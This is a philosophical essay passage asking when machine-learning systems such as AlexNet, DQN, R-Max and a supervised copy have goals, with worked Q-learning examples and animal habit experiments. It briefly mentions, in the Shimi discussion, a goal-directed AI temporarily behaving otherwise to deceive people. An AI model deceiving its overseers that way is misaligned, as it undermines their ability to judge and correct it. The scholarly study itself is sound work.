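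Both objections concern people who can think about a result in advance. A history of effects may still explain how simpler systems come to have goals, but that explanation has to exclude the gas leak.

### Dretske's bird and the image classifier

The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action requires learning. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets it out, outputs of type B are actions only if:

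- internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment,
- the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
- it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Imagine a bird that pecks at things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so pecking in that state brings a reward, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. If the state had come and gone regardless of the pellets, pecking would rarely have brought food and the connection would probably not have formed. The correlation between the state and the pellets helps to explain why the bird now pecks. Dretske concluded that the bird's behaviour is governed by a thought, roughly that there are red pellets in front of it.

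A thermostat meets the first condition but has never learned anything. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that correlates with the season. It has not learned to do this either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin thinks there is more to say in defence of the learning requirement, but he grants it to Dretske and argues that Dretske's account is too generous in another way.

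Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives a picture and gives each category a probability. The training program then supplies the correct label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the correct category more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to output "panda". Training kept the connection between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin does not think it pursues any goal. Its function is to classify images, but something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

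AlexNet is a problem for Wright too. It has its present weights because of the effects of earlier versions, which training kept or changed according to how well their outputs matched the labels. One could reply that AlexNet does have a goal, which is to get the labels right. Butlin's main evidence against this is that people do not naturally describe AlexNet as an agent, but this is weak evidence unless some underlying difference explains why they do not.

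### The instrumental view

Butlin finds this difference in whether a system learns from what its outputs lead to. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if:

- through a process that includes learning, it has come to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

He explains the second clause in two parts. First, information about which inputs follow which outputs in which situations must influence the process. Second, the process must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment. He also intends this as an account of goals, and holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense. He distinguishes this sense from having a goal in mind, and from what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with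 habit.

Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it meets both clauses. A robot that an engineer has programmed to cross a particular maze efficiently produces instrumental outputs, but it is not an agent on his account because it has not learned them. He also excludes a planner that works entirely from a model supplied by its programmer. Wright's formula implies that the maze robot moves for the sake of reaching the exit, but on Butlin's account the goal seems to belong only to the engineer, because the robot's moves are not connected with the exit through its own learning.

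To deal with the gas leak, he draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea rather than trying to repair Wright's formula. Shea lists particular processes that can give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. These two belong on the list because they can build complicated systems by accumulating small improvements, and those systems can then reach the same outcome in varied conditions. The leak has no such history, because nothing altered it according to how well it poisoned people.

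Training improved AlexNet's outputs, but not in response to their later effects. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Its training set is an unordered collection of labelled pictures, and mistaking a panda for a cat has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, the training algorithm would not respond to that effect, because it compares each output only with the label for the same picture.

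In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a numerical reward, and the output affects the next input. DQN (Deep Q-Network), published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games this way, as well as people do. It receives the pixels on the screen, outputs joystick moves and button presses, and gets its reward from changes in the score. Nobody tells it the correct move. A move may leave the score unchanged and still be the only way to reach the part of the game with the most points.

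DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which is a form of temporal-difference learning. It estimates a value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. The value is the total reward that the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate, α, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that uses one more step of experience.

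### Two rooms

Suppose a machine starts in room 1, where it can either stay or go. Staying gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going gives a reward of 0 and leads to room 2, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All value estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9.

On the first trip to room 2, "go" brings no reward and leads to a room whose action still has a value of 0:

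0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0

The action in room 2 then pays 10, so its value rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip, "go" still brings no immediate reward, but it now leads to an action with a value of 5:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The value of "stay" can never rise above 1, so "go" has overtaken it.

| Trip to room 2 | Value of "go" afterwards | Value of the action in room 2 afterwards |
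|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

As the value of the action in room 2 approaches 10, the value of "go" approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the machine has to make the early trips to room 2 first. After a single "stay", the value of "stay" is 0.5 and the value of "go" is 0, so a machine that always took the higher-valued action would never reach room 2. Designers therefore make such machines sometimes choose at random.

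With a discount of 0, the machine updates the value of "go" towards 0 on every trip, so it stays at 0. The value of the action in room 2 still rises towards 10, but this doesn't affect the value of "go". The machine settles on "stay" and gets 1 per episode when it could have had 10. With a discount above 0, the value of "go" depends on where "go" leads, so it would stay at 0 if the door opened onto an empty room instead. AlexNet's training lacks this sensitivity to instrumental value.

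Like temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo control has this property. The system follows one policy through many complete episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It then changes its policy to favour the actions with higher averages, and repeats. In the two-room example, every episode that begins with "go" has a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so "go" gets its final value after a single trip. The system doesn't record which room came next, so room 2 affects the value of "go" only through the total, but Butlin thinks this is enough for agency.

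R-Max, by contrast, learns an explicit model of its environment. One table records the situation expected after each action, and another records the reward expected in each situation. To choose an action, R-Max adds up the expected rewards for every possible sequence of a fixed number of actions, then takes the first action of the best sequence. In room 1, looking one step ahead would give 1 for "stay" and 0 for "go", while looking two steps ahead would give 1 and 10. Q-learning passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it, whereas R-Max searches forward from the present, but both choose "go" because of the reward behind the door.

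### Rewards that lead nowhere

A multi-armed bandit problem is like a row of slot machines with different average payouts. The learner has to find out which machine pays best. On each turn it pulls one lever, receives a payout and faces the same row again. Butlin argues that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents, although they learn from reward and increase their total reward. The situation never changes, so they cannot do better by exploiting the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

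This seems wrong at first. A learner that has come to pull the third lever because it pays best satisfies both of Wright's conditions, with the payout as G. Someone who presses a switch to light a room has a goal even if she wants nothing further from the light. Researchers in the field also do not draw the line where Butlin does. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count bandits among the standard models of an environment. They also discuss the "reward hypothesis", which treats every goal as the maximisation of total reward and so would presumably give a bandit learner a goal. They think the hypothesis is limited, because a single reward scale cannot express the goals of someone who finds happiness and justice impossible to compare. They also complain that the field has no standard model of an agent, so its usage is a weak guide to what has a goal.

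But there is a good argument on Butlin's side. Suppose that engineers train a classifier on the pictures used to train AlexNet, but don't give it the correct labels. Instead, it gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the situation varies from turn to turn but the outputs don't affect which situation comes next. After enough training, the classifier might label pictures just as AlexNet does. Anyone who thinks that bandit learners have goals should say that this classifier has the goal of getting points. They would then find it hard to explain why AlexNet has no goal, when it learned the same task from more informative feedback.

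The zero-discount machine in the two rooms is also a bandit learner in effect, because it treats each room as a separate problem. A second machine, with a discount of 0.05, also settles on "stay", because its value for "go" tends to 0.5. But if the reward in room 2 were 30 instead of 10, that value would tend to 1.5 and the second machine would learn to go, whereas the zero-discount machine would not learn to go however large the reward in room 2. On Butlin's view, only the second machine is an agent. It is odd that such a small change to one number should give a machine a goal, but the change does affect what the machine can learn.

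Some bandit learners do produce outputs for the sake of what comes later. Suppose that lever A always pays 1. Lever B pays either 3 every time or nothing every time, and the chance that it pays 3 is one in four. The machine has two pulls. One pull of B is worth 0.75 on average, which is less than A pays, and pulling A twice gives 2. But if the machine begins with B, it can pull B again after a payout of 3 and switch to A after a payout of nothing. The average total is then

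¼ × (3 + 3) + ¾ × (0 + 1) = 2.25

A machine that works this out will start with B because of what the result allows it to do next. The levers are the same on the second pull, but the machine has more information. Butlin's claim that bandit systems are not *generally* agents leaves room for a machine like this one. A learner that only averages past payouts pulls a lever because of the payout, not because of anything the payout makes possible. It has a goal by Wright's standard but not by Butlin's. Wright and Butlin could agree on every fact about how this learner works and still disagree about whether it has a goal, so examining it more closely would not show which of them is right.

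### Must the effect come back as an input?

Butlin's second clause is about how outputs affect later inputs. *Agency from a causal perspective* describes acting for reasons without mentioning inputs. Its example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. He would have the same reason if he were about to move abroad and never see the lawn again. People also write wills for effects they will not live to see. Even in the two rooms, the action that gives a reward of 10 ends the episode, so no further input follows it.

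Even the learning process does not strictly need effects that return as inputs. Suppose a sprinkler controller's only input is the day, Saturday or Sunday. On Saturday it can water the lawn or leave it dry, and on Sunday it can only wait. On Sunday evening it receives a reward of 10 if the grass is green, which happens only if it watered on Saturday, and 0 otherwise. Sunday follows Saturday whatever the controller does, so its outputs do not affect its next input.

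Monte Carlo control solves this problem. With a discount of 0.9, weekends that begin with watering have a total of 9 and the others have a total of 0, so the controller learns to water. Q-learning fails because the next input is "Sunday" whether or not the controller waters. It therefore updates both Saturday values towards 0.9 times the current estimate for Sunday, and has no systematic way to credit the watering.

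The Monte Carlo controller waters the lawn because of an effect that comes a day later, much as the machine in room 1 goes through the door because of what lies behind it. But Butlin's clause, taken literally, excludes the controller, because its learning isn't influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs. Counting the reward as an input would allow the clause to include the controller. But a bandit learner's outputs would then change its inputs too, and Butlin would lose his reason for excluding it.

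It would be better to require sensitivity to how outputs change the *environment*, where those changes affect later reward. Reinforcement learning usually calls the system's input the "state", which obscures the difference between the input and the environment. In the sprinkler case, the input is only the name of the day, while the state of the environment includes the wet soil. Under the revised requirement, the controller qualifies and the simple bandit learner still does not, because pulling a lever doesn't change the row of machines. The revision also fits Butlin's view that Monte Carlo control is sufficient for agency, even though a system using it need not represent where its actions lead. The controller still needed feedback during learning, since the grass could not have shaped its policy if the reward had not depended on the grass. But that feedback was part of how the controller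 learned to act for the sake of green grass, and need not be part of what it is to act for that purpose.

### Supervised learning inside a game player

The contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning may not be sharp enough for Butlin's argument to work. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft on what AI suggests about human learning, that supervised learning underlies a surprising range of systems, including game players. In chess, the only raw feedback is a win or a loss after a long series of moves. Temporal-difference methods turn this into a prediction problem by training the system to estimate how promising a position is. Later experience supplies the target for each estimate, as a label does for a picture.

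On the second trip in the two-room example, the machine's estimate for "go" was 0, the target was 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the update moved the estimate halfway to the target. A program that learns to predict house prices from past sales could make the same adjustment, so an engineer who saw only this step could not tell which kind of learning it belonged to.

The two kinds of learning differ in where the target comes from. The label on a picture of a panda is "panda" whatever AlexNet outputs. On the machine's second trip, the target for "go" was 4.5 because "go" led to room 2, where the machine had received a reward before. If it had stayed, it would have had no target for "go" that time. The target also changes as the machine learns, from 0 on the first trip to 4.5 on the second and 6.75 on the third, while AlexNet's labels stay the same.

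Rothschild arranges systems on a spectrum according to how much work it takes to generate the feedback. A language model is close to ordinary supervised learning, because its target is the next word in an existing text. An image generator needs a more ingenious method, in which developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. This feedback takes some work to produce, but it does not depend on the effects of the network's outputs, because the network's predictions do not influence what noise the developers add. A system further along the spectrum is therefore not necessarily more sensitive to instrumental value.

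He also accepts that supervised learning is only one component of these systems and that the whole system is not a case of supervised learning. His argument is therefore compatible with Butlin's, but it shows that the contrast lies in the whole loop of output, effect and feedback. To find out whether a system learned from the effects of its outputs, an engineer has to trace where its training targets came from, because the rule for adjusting the weights can be the same either way.

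### Beyond the minimum

The conditions discussed so far are meant to define the lowest level of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in a range of forms. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

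R-Max is a system of this kind. Its tables record that "go" leads to room 2 and that room 2 gives a reward of 10, and it combines the two facts when it chooses. Q-learning stores only a value close to 9 for "go", which reflects the same facts without recording them. If room 2 stopped giving a reward, a model-based learner that updated its reward table on every visit would stop going after one unrewarded trip. The Q-learner, starting from values of 9 for "go", 10 for the action in room 2 and 1 for "stay", would need six unrewarded trips before the value of "go" fell below that of "stay".

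Others would set the minimum higher. According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of agents is their ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. R-Max seems to qualify, since it computes what would follow from actions it does not take. DQN is a doubtful case because it estimates how much reward an alternative move would bring but need not represent what would happen after that move.

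In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) thinks that systems become more agentive partly by having better ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that existing accounts of agency in AI have largely overlooked this. A machine that learns to maximise one score can have a single purpose without any special mechanism for unity, but a household assistant with a dozen competing tasks cannot rely on its behaviour being unified without one.

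On some biologically inspired accounts, none of these machines would have a goal. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes theories on which a system's goals are its own because pursuing them helps the system stay alive, or at least maintain itself in some similar way. DQN does not maintain itself by scoring points. Butlin sets these theories aside because they focus on living things, so his account does not answer them. Under these theories, the Q-learner, the Monte Carlo learner and R-Max would count as alike, as they would to an observer who saw only that each trained machine leaves room 1 by the same door.

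## Can two machines that behave alike differ in whether they have goals?

Suppose engineers freeze the Q-learner's values once it has learned to leave room 1 for the reward of 10 in room 2. It now goes through the door every time. The engineers record what it does in each room and use these records as labels to train a second machine by supervised learning, until the second machine gives the same output as the Q-learner in every room.

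If the learner could still update its values, it would stop going to room 2 after six unrewarded trips once the room was emptied, while the copy would keep going there for ever. But a frozen learner would also keep going, so no experiment on their outputs can distinguish the two machines. Whether one has a goal that the other lacks depends on whether having a goal depends on a machine's history, its behaviour or its current computation.

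### The copy's history

Butlin argues that the reinforcement learner is an agent and the copy is not. He is responding to some people's argument that copies like this one make reinforcement learning unnecessary for agency, because if we know how a reinforcement learner behaves in each situation, we can train another system to do the same by supervised learning. The learner came to go through the door because of information about what happened when it did. The copy's training program only compared outputs with labels, and it would have taught the copy to go through the door even if someone had emptied room 2 the day after the engineers wrote the labels.

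The two kinds of training also set different standards of success. Suppose an engineer had written the label "stay" by mistake. A copy that learned to stay would have learned perfectly, because it was trained only to match the labels. A learner that settled on staying would have missed an available reward. Butlin thinks that having a goal means being subject to a standard of this second kind, and that the standard comes from the system's history.

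He also considers defining an agent as anything that can learn from the effects of its outputs. An untrained machine that chose at random would then be an agent, and a fully trained one would stop being an agent when its engineers stopped its learning. He prefers to define actions first, as outputs that occur because of the right kind of learning. On this view, a machine becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its learning stops.

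One objection is that the learner's history of rewards also shaped the copy. The label for room 1 is "go" because going led the learner to a reward. If room 2 had always been empty, the learner would have settled on "stay", and so would the copy. Butlin accepts that, in a sense, the copy produces its outputs for their instrumental value. But he points out that this value explains the copy's outputs only because it shaped the copy's training data, whereas the learner's own algorithm was sensitive to that value.

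Ordinary file copying makes this reply harder to defend. Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations of algorithms. Suppose an engineer copies the learner's stored values to a new computer, where no learning has taken place. If the new implementation is not an agent, then restoring a program from a backup can deprive it of its goal. If it is an agent, then copying a file can pass on a history, and Butlin needs to explain why training on labels cannot. He could say that the file preserves the values that learning produced, 9 for "go" and 1 for "stay", while the labels record only which was higher. But engineers could train a machine to output those numbers too.

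Philosophers discuss a more extreme case, the swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms in a swamp by chance. It has never learned anything and has no ancestors, yet it walks and talks as the original would. If goals require a history of learning, the swampman has no goals when it first reaches for a glass of water. Butlin thinks the swampman would not immediately be an agent.

Many people will find that hard to believe about the swampman but easy to believe about a simple machine. Only one entry in the two-room table involves a choice, so someone could have filled it in by tossing a coin, and hardly anyone would say that a machine with that table was trying to get the reward. The difference may be that the swampman can remember where the glasses are (or seem to), compare ways of getting one and change its mind, while the two-room machine only looks up an entry. If that is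 why we disagree with Butlin about the swampman, we are judging it by how it works now.

A planner challenges the historical answer more directly. Suppose a programmer gives a machine the facts that "go" leads to room 2 and that room 2 contains a reward of 10, and the machine uses them to calculate that going is better than staying. R-Max does the same calculation with facts it has learned by exploring. Butlin counts only R-Max as an agent, and remarks that planners have little autonomy. But if engineers freeze R-Max, it can no longer correct its tables, so from then on it has no more autonomy than the planner. If someone then empties room 2, both machines will make the mistake of going there. The historical answer has to treat them differently because of how R-Max got its tables, even though that no longer affects what either machine can do.

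### Predicting a machine by its goals

Daniel Dennett's test is how well we can predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* summarises his three "stances". From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do by applying the laws of physics to its components. From the design stance, we treat it as made of parts that each have a job, as when an engineer thinks of a circuit as logic gates. From the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and desires to it and expect it to do what would be rational given both. Dennett suggests moving to a higher stance only if it makes our predictions more accurate or easier to work out. On his view, if the intentional stance works well enough for a system, that system really does have beliefs, whatever is inside it, and the review extends this to goals.

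On this view the learner and the copy must get the same verdict. Which verdict is less clear, because a machine with two inputs leaves little to predict from the intentional stance. Dennett says something similar about simple regulators. We could move one from controlling temperature to controlling speed without changing anything inside it, so its states do not tie it to one environment. A system with richer senses would detect the change and adjust. The two-room table could likewise control a lift with two floors, and nothing in it would make "get the reward" a better description of its goal than "reach the upper floor".

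Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, also argued for defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone. People worry about goal-directed AI because of what it might do, so he thought two systems that always behaved alike should count as equally goal-directed. This does not follow. An infection and an allergy that cause the same cough are still different illnesses, even if a family cares about the infection only because of the coughing.

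In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi restated his position more carefully. He denied being a behaviourist who avoids talk of mental states, since Dennett's approach ascribes beliefs and desires. He also accepted that a system's internal structure and training are useful evidence, because nobody can watch a system in every situation. One reader objected that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of, for example to deceive people. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to behave in a goal-directed way to accomplish its goal. This reply defends the definition but helps little if someone has to judge the system before then.

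### Machines that look everything up

The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known problem for judging minds by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, though it would talk as well as an intelligent person. In the same way, a big enough table of stored responses could match any planner in every situation, and a purely behavioural account would have to count the table as equally goal-directed.

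One reply is that the tables people can actually build behave differently from planners in some situations. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm, which searches possible continuations and assumes both players will choose their best moves. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program is still unbeatable, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah proposes that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal.

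Shah's comparison is not quite even, because the minimax program receives the rules as an input and the table does not. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A table that also received the rules could cover both versions of the game with twice as many entries. But somebody would have to add the new entries, whereas the minimax program needs only the new rule. A table for conversation would be far too large to build. Even if people could say only 1,000 different sentences, Block's machine would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies for the tenth turn alone.

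So people who use a behavioural account will rarely mistake a real machine that runs on a lookup table for a planner. But Block's point was about what intelligence is, and the size of the table does not affect that. Anyone who defines goals by behaviour has to accept that the enormous table would have goals.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested another reply, that goal-directed behaviour went into creating the table. Shah agreed that some goal must pick out the wanted moves from all the possible ones, but said that this goal need not be inside the AI system. He later added to his post that agents which show goal-directed behaviour because they are looking at another agent are not goal-directed themselves. This seems to count against calling the supervised copy goal-directed, and it makes an agent's history matter in an account that was supposed to be about behaviour.

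### Everything maximises something

Shah is better known for another argument, which starts from an observation that others had made before him, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes. Many researchers model a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. They then describe a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. But take any behaviour whatever and let

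U = 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does, and U = 0 otherwise.

Any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, or a dripping tap. So if having a goal meant maximising some utility function, everything would have a goal.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the argument but thought it missed a connection. He wrote that a system seems goal-directed to us if modelling it as a maximiser is our *best* way to predict it. We could predict a chess program by working through its source code by hand, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do in its place if we wanted to win. But a program can predict the twitching robot just by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose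 the behaviour with the highest U would be much longer and no more accurate.

The length of the shortest program that accurately predicts a machine's behavior gives a fairly objective test of whether the machine has a goal. If a robot in a maze of 1,000 squares takes the shortest route to whichever square we name as the exit, a full table of its moves needs a million entries, one for each pair of position and exit. A program that predicts the robot by its goal needs only a map of the 1,000 squares and a few dozen lines of code to find the shortest route. If the exit never moves, the table needs only 1,000 entries, and the program with the map is little or no shorter.

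Fernandez points out that the result depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. This hardly matters for a large system. In the two-room case, the fixed amount could easily exceed the length of the whole program, so the test would not be reliable for either machine.

His other measure, ease of prediction, varies from one person to the next. Shah answered that the best model many of his relatives have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. An engineer who has read the two-room table can predict both machines without mentioning goals, while a visitor who has only heard about the reward might find it useful to assume a goal. Whether the machines have a goal presumably shouldn't depend on whether the visitor has read the table.

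### What happens inside

A third approach is to examine the computation that produces an output. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program can solve a maze either by using good rules of thumb or by depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before going back to try another. The program's route may not show which method it used.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Richard Ngo also looks for goals in a system's cognition, but asks for more than search. His account, one of the proposals that *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* compares, lists six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

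- understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- considering many possible plans
- judging plans by their outcomes
- taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
- acting as a unified whole
- changing its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo thinks a system's goals are built from whatever concepts it has. Two robots might both head for a green exit door, one because it is looking for an exit and the other because it is looking for something green. They would behave alike until someone painted the door red.

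On the mechanistic answer, the learner and the copy are again alike, because neither considers alternatives before it goes through the door. R-Max and the planner both count as goal-directed, because they search. The mechanistic answer therefore groups these machines differently from the historical one. In the table, all four are frozen and choose to go through the door.

| Machine | Historical answer (Butlin) | Behavioural answer | Mechanistic answer (internal search) |
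|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | has a goal | same verdict for all four | no goal |
| Supervised copy | no goal | same verdict for all four | no goal |
| R-Max | has a goal | same verdict for all four | has a goal |
| Planner with a supplied model | no goal | same verdict for all four | has a goal |

DQN, which plays Atari games, is the main difficulty for the search definition. It picks the move with the highest estimated value without working out what would follow. Yet it has learned to give up points now for more points later, which is the kind of behavior that leads people to say a system has goals.

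If DQN's comparison of values counts as a small search, then AlexNet is searching too, because it classifies an image by picking the category with the highest number. Butlin uses these two systems to argue against any account based only on what happens in the moment. Neither reasons much before it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons, and in this respect DQN has more in common with R-Max.

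A defender of the mechanistic answer can accept that DQN has no goal of its own and is only good at getting points. That is less odd than it sounds, because insects do many useful things without knowing what those things are for. Or the defender can say that the two systems' numbers differ in kind, since DQN's are estimates of future reward and AlexNet's are probabilities that a label is correct. They would then have to explain what makes DQN's numbers estimates of future reward. If the explanation is that learning adjusted them towards the rewards that followed, the mechanistic answer depends on the machine's history after all.

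### Degrees and dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out too much. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs it. At a higher level, it works out what to do from separate representations of where actions lead and how valuable those outcomes are.
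- **Autonomy:** it can start behaving without someone prompting it. At a higher level, it relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without needing someone else to act on its outputs.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

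For the lowest level of goal-directedness, Dung follows Dennett and asks only whether ascribing goals helps us to predict, understand or control the system. He adds that the patterns that make this useful do not depend on the observer, which would help with the case of the visitor who reads the table. The learner and the copy are therefore equally goal-directed at this level, but only the learner scores above zero on planning. Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one, so the learner has more agency than its copy.

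The learner and the planner can't be ranked this way. The planner scores higher on goal-directedness, because it represents outcomes and their values separately, while the learner has only a value for each action. But the learner scores higher on planning. Dung agrees with Butlin that sensitivity to instrumental value counts only if the system has learned it, so the planner scores zero on planning even though planning is all it does. This also fits badly with Dung's requirement that an account of agency be neutral about origins. He means mainly that evolution and engineering can both produce agents, but on his planning dimension the planner differs from R-Max only in where its tables came from.

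Dung's profiles still make it easier to see what people disagree about. Someone who thinks a history of learning is irrelevant can change the two scores that depend on it, planning and autonomy, and keep the rest.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts that engineers could discover. Training records can show whether a machine learned from the effects of its outputs, tests in new situations can show whether it adapts, and looking inside it can show whether it searches. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has mechanisms that store information about a goal or only appears to have one.

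How often the behavioural and mechanistic answers differ is also a factual question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, given sufficiently complicated goals and a sufficiently diverse environment, a system that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have goal-directed mechanisms. The size of Block's table makes this plausible, since a machine that must handle very many situations can hardly store a response for each. If the conjecture is true, the two answers will seldom differ for capable systems, although they may still differ for small ones.

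But we already know everything about the learner and its copy: how each learned, what each will do in both rooms and what happens inside them. People who still disagree about which has a goal are disagreeing about what the word "goal" is for. Biologists face a similar question when they describe an animal's traits as means to survival and reproduction. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Samir Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true and, if not, whether they are a bias science should get rid of or a useful heuristic.

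Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that we can't tell how detailed a goal is by observing behaviour or inspecting mechanisms. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted only to win, or to win in under an hour. This is a good reason to distrust a precise statement of a machine's goal, but not every answer depends on the observer. Once we decide to ask whether a machine's training responded to later effects, the answer is the same whoever asks.

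The choice of definition should depend on what we want to know. We can predict what the frozen learner will do when room 2 is empty from its table alone, or just as well from the copy's table. To say that the learner is making a *mistake* when it goes there, we need a standard that it fails to meet, and its history of learning from reward provides one. The copy also goes into the empty room, but its choice is still correct by the standard of its own training.

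## How can one test whether effects explain a system's outputs?

Someone who has no record of a machine's training can still change what its outputs lead to and see whether the outputs change. Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on animals since the early 1980s. A rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing by itself. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the expectation drives it and a habit if the sight of the lever does, though a habit may still bring food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* attributes the difference to whether the animal has a representation of the goal in memory when it acts.

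### Spoiling the reward

The usual test is outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, which went roughly like this:

1. Animals learned to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, Adams paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that they came to dislike it.
3. The animals went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and Adams measured how much they pressed.

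None of the animals had ever pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they had a reason to press less only if they connected pressing with the food. Animals with moderate training did press less. After much longer training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, devaluation no longer affected pressing. The lever must deliver no food in the last stage because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out, food would allow new learning. An animal that got the devalued food by pressing could slowly unlearn even a habit.

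An animal might also press less because it feels ill or full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this with two flavours of a nutritional drink. Each mouse had 45 minutes to drink the flavour it had earned by pressing before one test, and 45 minutes to drink the other flavour before another. The mice drank about as much on both days, so fullness could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

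A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the reward just as attractive but changes how it depends on the action. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents the reward. An animal that presses a lever to get food should stop, while one that presses from habit should continue for some time.

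Psychologists have had trouble producing habits in people in the laboratory. Tricomi and colleagues were the first to report a laboratory experiment in which longer training made people's responses more habitual, but *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to replicate the result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made responses feel more automatic to the participants, but the responses did not become less sensitive to the outcome's value. Practice may need to continue for weeks or months to have a measurable effect.

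Some researchers think that people form habits so fast that extra training adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* instead attributes the lack of a training effect to weak devaluation. Experimenters can't force people to eat a snack until they are sick of it, overeating carries a stigma, and participants may misunderstand the task's purpose. Someone who keeps pressing for crisps after eating a large bowl of them may have a habit, or may still want crisps. Any use of the test therefore requires separate evidence that the reward has lost its value.

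### The two rooms without a reward

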